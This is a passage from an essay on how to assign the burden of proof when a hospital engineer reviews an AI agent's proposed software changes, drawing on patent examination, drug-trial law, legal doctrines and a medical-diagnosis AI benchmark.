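Third, reviewers should have to record their reasons for an approval, just as they do for a refusal. Patent examiners have to write down why they reject an application but not why they allow one, so allowing one is less work. The engineer could record the reasons in one sentence: "I ran the tests for infants, missing weights and maximum doses, and all three passed." The patent studies can't show how much this rule would help, because examiners at every grade face the same unequal paperwork.

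Fourth, the reviewer should record a view before she reads the AI's case. Spillner and colleagues' experiment on student dropouts suggests that she can still be swayed after doing this. But if the engineer has written "80 percent, and I'm worried about infants", she can later ask what in the file raised her estimate above 90. The hospital can also compare her first and final views with what happened, and learn whether the agent's explanations improve her decisions.

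The fifth rule, that refusals carry no penalty, is harder to get right. Penalties can affect whole institutions. Wasserman told the US Senate that the Patent Office collects issuance and renewal fees only on patents it grants, and that researchers had found it grants more patents when it is short of money. She and Frakes proposed raising examination fees to cover the full cost of examination, so that the office would depend less on income from granted patents.

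In the cost model, a single reviewer faces the same pressure. If she loses 60 hours by approving unsound work and 10 by defending a refusal, she is better off approving whenever she is more than 83 percent sure the work is sound. If defending a refusal takes 15 hours, that threshold falls to 75 percent, and she will approve the unread change that has an 80 percent chance of being sound.

But if refusing has no consequences for her, a reviewer who cares only about her own time should refuse everything, since approving always carries some risk. Penalizing her whenever refused work later proves sound would correct this on average, but it would also punish sensible decisions. When she was 80 percent confident in the change, she was right to refuse it, even though it was probably sound. A manager could instead read a sample of her approvals and refusals and judge whether each was reasonable given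 what she knew. She could still refuse for lack of evidence, but only after looking at the evidence she had time to check.

### What refusal by default costs

A reviewer who refuses whenever she is unsure will block a lot of good work. If she refuses 100 unread changes that each have an 80 percent chance of being sound, she turns away about 80 good ones. Refusing is still better if a wrong approval does nine times as much harm as a wrong refusal. Counting each wrong refusal as one unit, refusing all 100 does 80 units of harm and approving them all does 180. But if the agent improves until 95 percent of its changes are sound, refusing them all does 95 units of harm and approving them all does only 45. A rule that protected patients last year could therefore hurt them this year, and the engineer might not notice because nobody sees the benefits of a change that was never installed.

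Strict requirements also affect which changes people propose. In *Optimal Proof Burdens, Deterrence, and the Chilling of Desirable Behavior*, Kaplow describes a trade-off in legal cases between deterring harmful conduct and discouraging useful conduct, and points out that proof burdens also matter in private decisions such as product launches. At the hospital, a proponent who expects a refusal might stop proposing valuable changes that are hard to document and submit only small ones that are easy to prove safe.

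A reviewer can also easily use "not shown" as an excuse to stall because she dislikes the agent, fears for her job or wants less work. Even an honest reviewer may come to treat the old software as safe because nobody asks her to justify keeping it.

Drug law partly addresses stalling. A clinical trial of a new drug may begin 30 days after its sponsor submits the required information, unless the government imposes a "clinical hold". Officials must explain the basis for the hold in writing. If the sponsor asks them to lift it, they must decide within 30 days and give reasons. Under the same law, a drug can't be sold to the public without prior approval, so the default is the opposite of the one for a limited trial.

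The hospital could do the same. A change that runs on one ward for a week, with a pharmacist checking every dose, might go ahead unless the engineer objects within five days. Installing it everywhere would still need her approval. For these larger decisions, she would have to say what evidence would satisfy her and, once the proponent supplies it, respond by a fixed date. If she still isn't persuaded, a second reviewer could decide. The deadline should limit how long she can take to respond, but her silence shouldn't count as approval, because the proponent could then win by sending more than she can read.

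### When the system has the better record

The case for placing the burden of proof on a reviewer who disagrees with the AI is much stronger when the AI is usually right and the reviewer usually isn't. In October 2026, Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced results for MAI-DxO, a diagnostic system, alongside a paper in *Science*. KSL's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026) explains that the system simulates a panel of medical experts. It chooses which questions to ask and tests to order, and revises its theories as results come in.

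The test used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and a set of more typical emergency cases. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025) describes the original version of the benchmark, in which a language model held each patient's information and released it on request.

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult journal cases | 83% | 36% with reference materials, 22% without |
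| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

A physician who disagrees with such a system should give a reason. If the two err independently and never make the same mistake, the emergency figures imply that the AI is right in 68 percent of disagreements, the physician in 15 percent, and neither in the rest. If the patient needs treatment now and there is no safer default, following the AI is the better choice unless the physician has information the AI lacks.

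Even so, her disagreement has lowered the chance that the AI is right from 80 to 68 percent. If the AI's diagnosis would lead to a dangerous operation and waiting a day is safe, 68 percent may be far too low to justify operating. So the dissenter should bear a burden of production, which she could meet by, for example, pointing out a drug the patient takes that isn't in the record. She wouldn't have to prove the AI wrong before anyone could delay the operation.

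EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) notes three limits to the evidence: the cases were simulations, Microsoft compared the system with individual physicians rather than specialist teams, and the scores don't measure patients' health afterwards. The physicians were also making their own diagnoses rather than reviewing the system's, and a doctor who couldn't work out a diagnosis might still spot a flaw in one. Microsoft plans a study at a Boston hospital that will compare the system's assessments with physicians' independent evaluations. Independence matters because a physician who has already seen the AI's answer may agree with it for that reason alone.

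At the hospital, an agent whose past changes were 95 percent sound would pass the 90 percent threshold before the engineer opened the file. In a well-known puzzle from legal theory about relying on such figures, a bus runs down a colour-blind woman in a town where Blue Bus owns 80 percent of the buses. It is 80 percent likely that Blue Bus was responsible, yet most people feel that she shouldn't win her lawsuit on this figure alone.

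One explanation is that a claimant should lose if they don't produce evidence that a court would reasonably expect. This applies to the engineer too, since a proponent can easily supply tests. Another problem is choosing which record to use, because an agent might be right about 95 percent of all changes but only 80 percent of those that affect doses. But a hospital approving software is not accusing anyone, so it has less reason than a court to distrust statistics. If the record covers enough similar changes, the hospital should use it.

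Checking can still be worthwhile when the record is good. If 95 percent of changes are sound, a check that exposes 90 percent of the unsound ones prevents an average of 0.045 wrong approvals per change checked. A check that takes an hour and a half is therefore worth doing whenever a wrong approval does more harm than losing about 33 hours of staff time. Checking also keeps the record up to date, which approving changes unread would not do.

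### Proofs that nobody could give

*Probatio diabolica*, or "devil's proof", is an old legal term for a requirement to prove something that a party cannot prove. Suppose a company patents a way of making an item, and a rival starts selling the same item. The company has to show that the rival used the patented process, but it can't see inside the rival's factory.

When a company suspects a rival of using its patented process but can't check, the law has two remedies. It can reverse the burden of proof by presuming that the rival used the process unless the rival shows otherwise. Or it can leave the burden on the company and give it a right to obtain information about the rival's process. The defendants in the Horizon cases needed one of these remedies, because they had to cast doubt on accounts without seeing the error records.

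If the engineer must find an error in 60 pages before she can refuse the change, she faces something close to a devil's proof, especially if nothing in those pages could reveal an error. The right to see more documents would make her position worse. She needs the first remedy, which puts the burden on the proponent, and a narrower form of the second, such as the right to have the agent run a test she chooses.

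The proponent can also face an impossible demand, such as proving that a change will never harm any patient. If the engineer asks for that, she makes refusal certain while appearing to leave the question open. She should have to name the conditions that matter, such as the drugs, patients and kinds of missing data, and say how convincing the evidence must be for each. The proponent could then meet the burden, or at least find out which part it can't meet.

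### Stakes, track record and access to evidence

People who argue about the burden of proof often appeal to how bad each mistake would be, who is usually right, or who can produce the evidence most cheaply. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* combines the last two. Its model multiplies the chance that the claim is true by the plaintiff's cost of proving it, and the chance that it is false by the defendant's cost of disproving it. The plaintiff bears the burden if the first product is smaller.

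The model fits some familiar rules. If a customer shows that a dry cleaner took in her dress and returned it damaged, courts may presume that the cleaner was careless, because the cleaner can more easily find out what happened. But in the model, both sides know what the evidence contains, so a party with a bad case saves the expense of presenting it. The engineer doesn't know whether the change contains an error, so she would have to spend 20 hours looking either way. This makes the reasons for putting the burden on the proponent stronger than in court.

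Stein (1996), in *Allocating the Burden of Proof in Sales Litigation*, argues that access to evidence should not decide who loses a close case. He follows the nineteenth-century scholar James Bradley Thayer, who held that better access justifies only a burden of production. Once a party has produced its evidence, both sides can examine it and the advantage disappears. Stein adds that a party who loses whenever the evidence is ambiguous has a reason to hide ambiguous evidence, even if it honestly believes its claim. A proponent might leave out a test with a puzzling result, so the engineer has another reason to choose some tests herself.

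This objection is persuasive for the hospital, though a proponent with 60 pages keeps its advantage until someone has time to examine them. When the evidence in a civil case is evenly balanced, Stein would leave things as they are, partly because changing them has costs. In the engineer's case, that favours keeping the old software.

Stein also repeats Vaughn Ball's warning against counting a track record twice. The engineer began at 80 percent because of how similar changes had turned out. If she checks the file and ends up exactly at the threshold, a manager shouldn't break the tie by saying that the agent is usually right, since her figure already includes its track record.

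The three considerations are more useful when each settles a different part of the decision.

| Consideration | What it should settle | Result for a routine change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stakes | The threshold and the default outcome | 90 percent, and the old software stays | Somebody has to estimate both losses, and the proponent may understate the risk |
| Track record | The reviewer's starting estimate | 80 percent | The record may come from easier work |
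| Access to evidence | Who must supply each piece of evidence | The proponent runs the test for infants | Whoever has the evidence may leave out the awkward parts |

The answer can change when the old software is the danger. Suppose it has started giving some children double doses, and the agent offers a repair. Wrongly refusing the repair is now about as bad as wrongly approving it, so the threshold for approval falls to 50 percent, and the agent's 80 percent success rate is enough to justify installing the repair unread. But if the pharmacists can calculate doses by hand for the next hour and a half, the engineer should use that time to check the claims that the decision depends on first.
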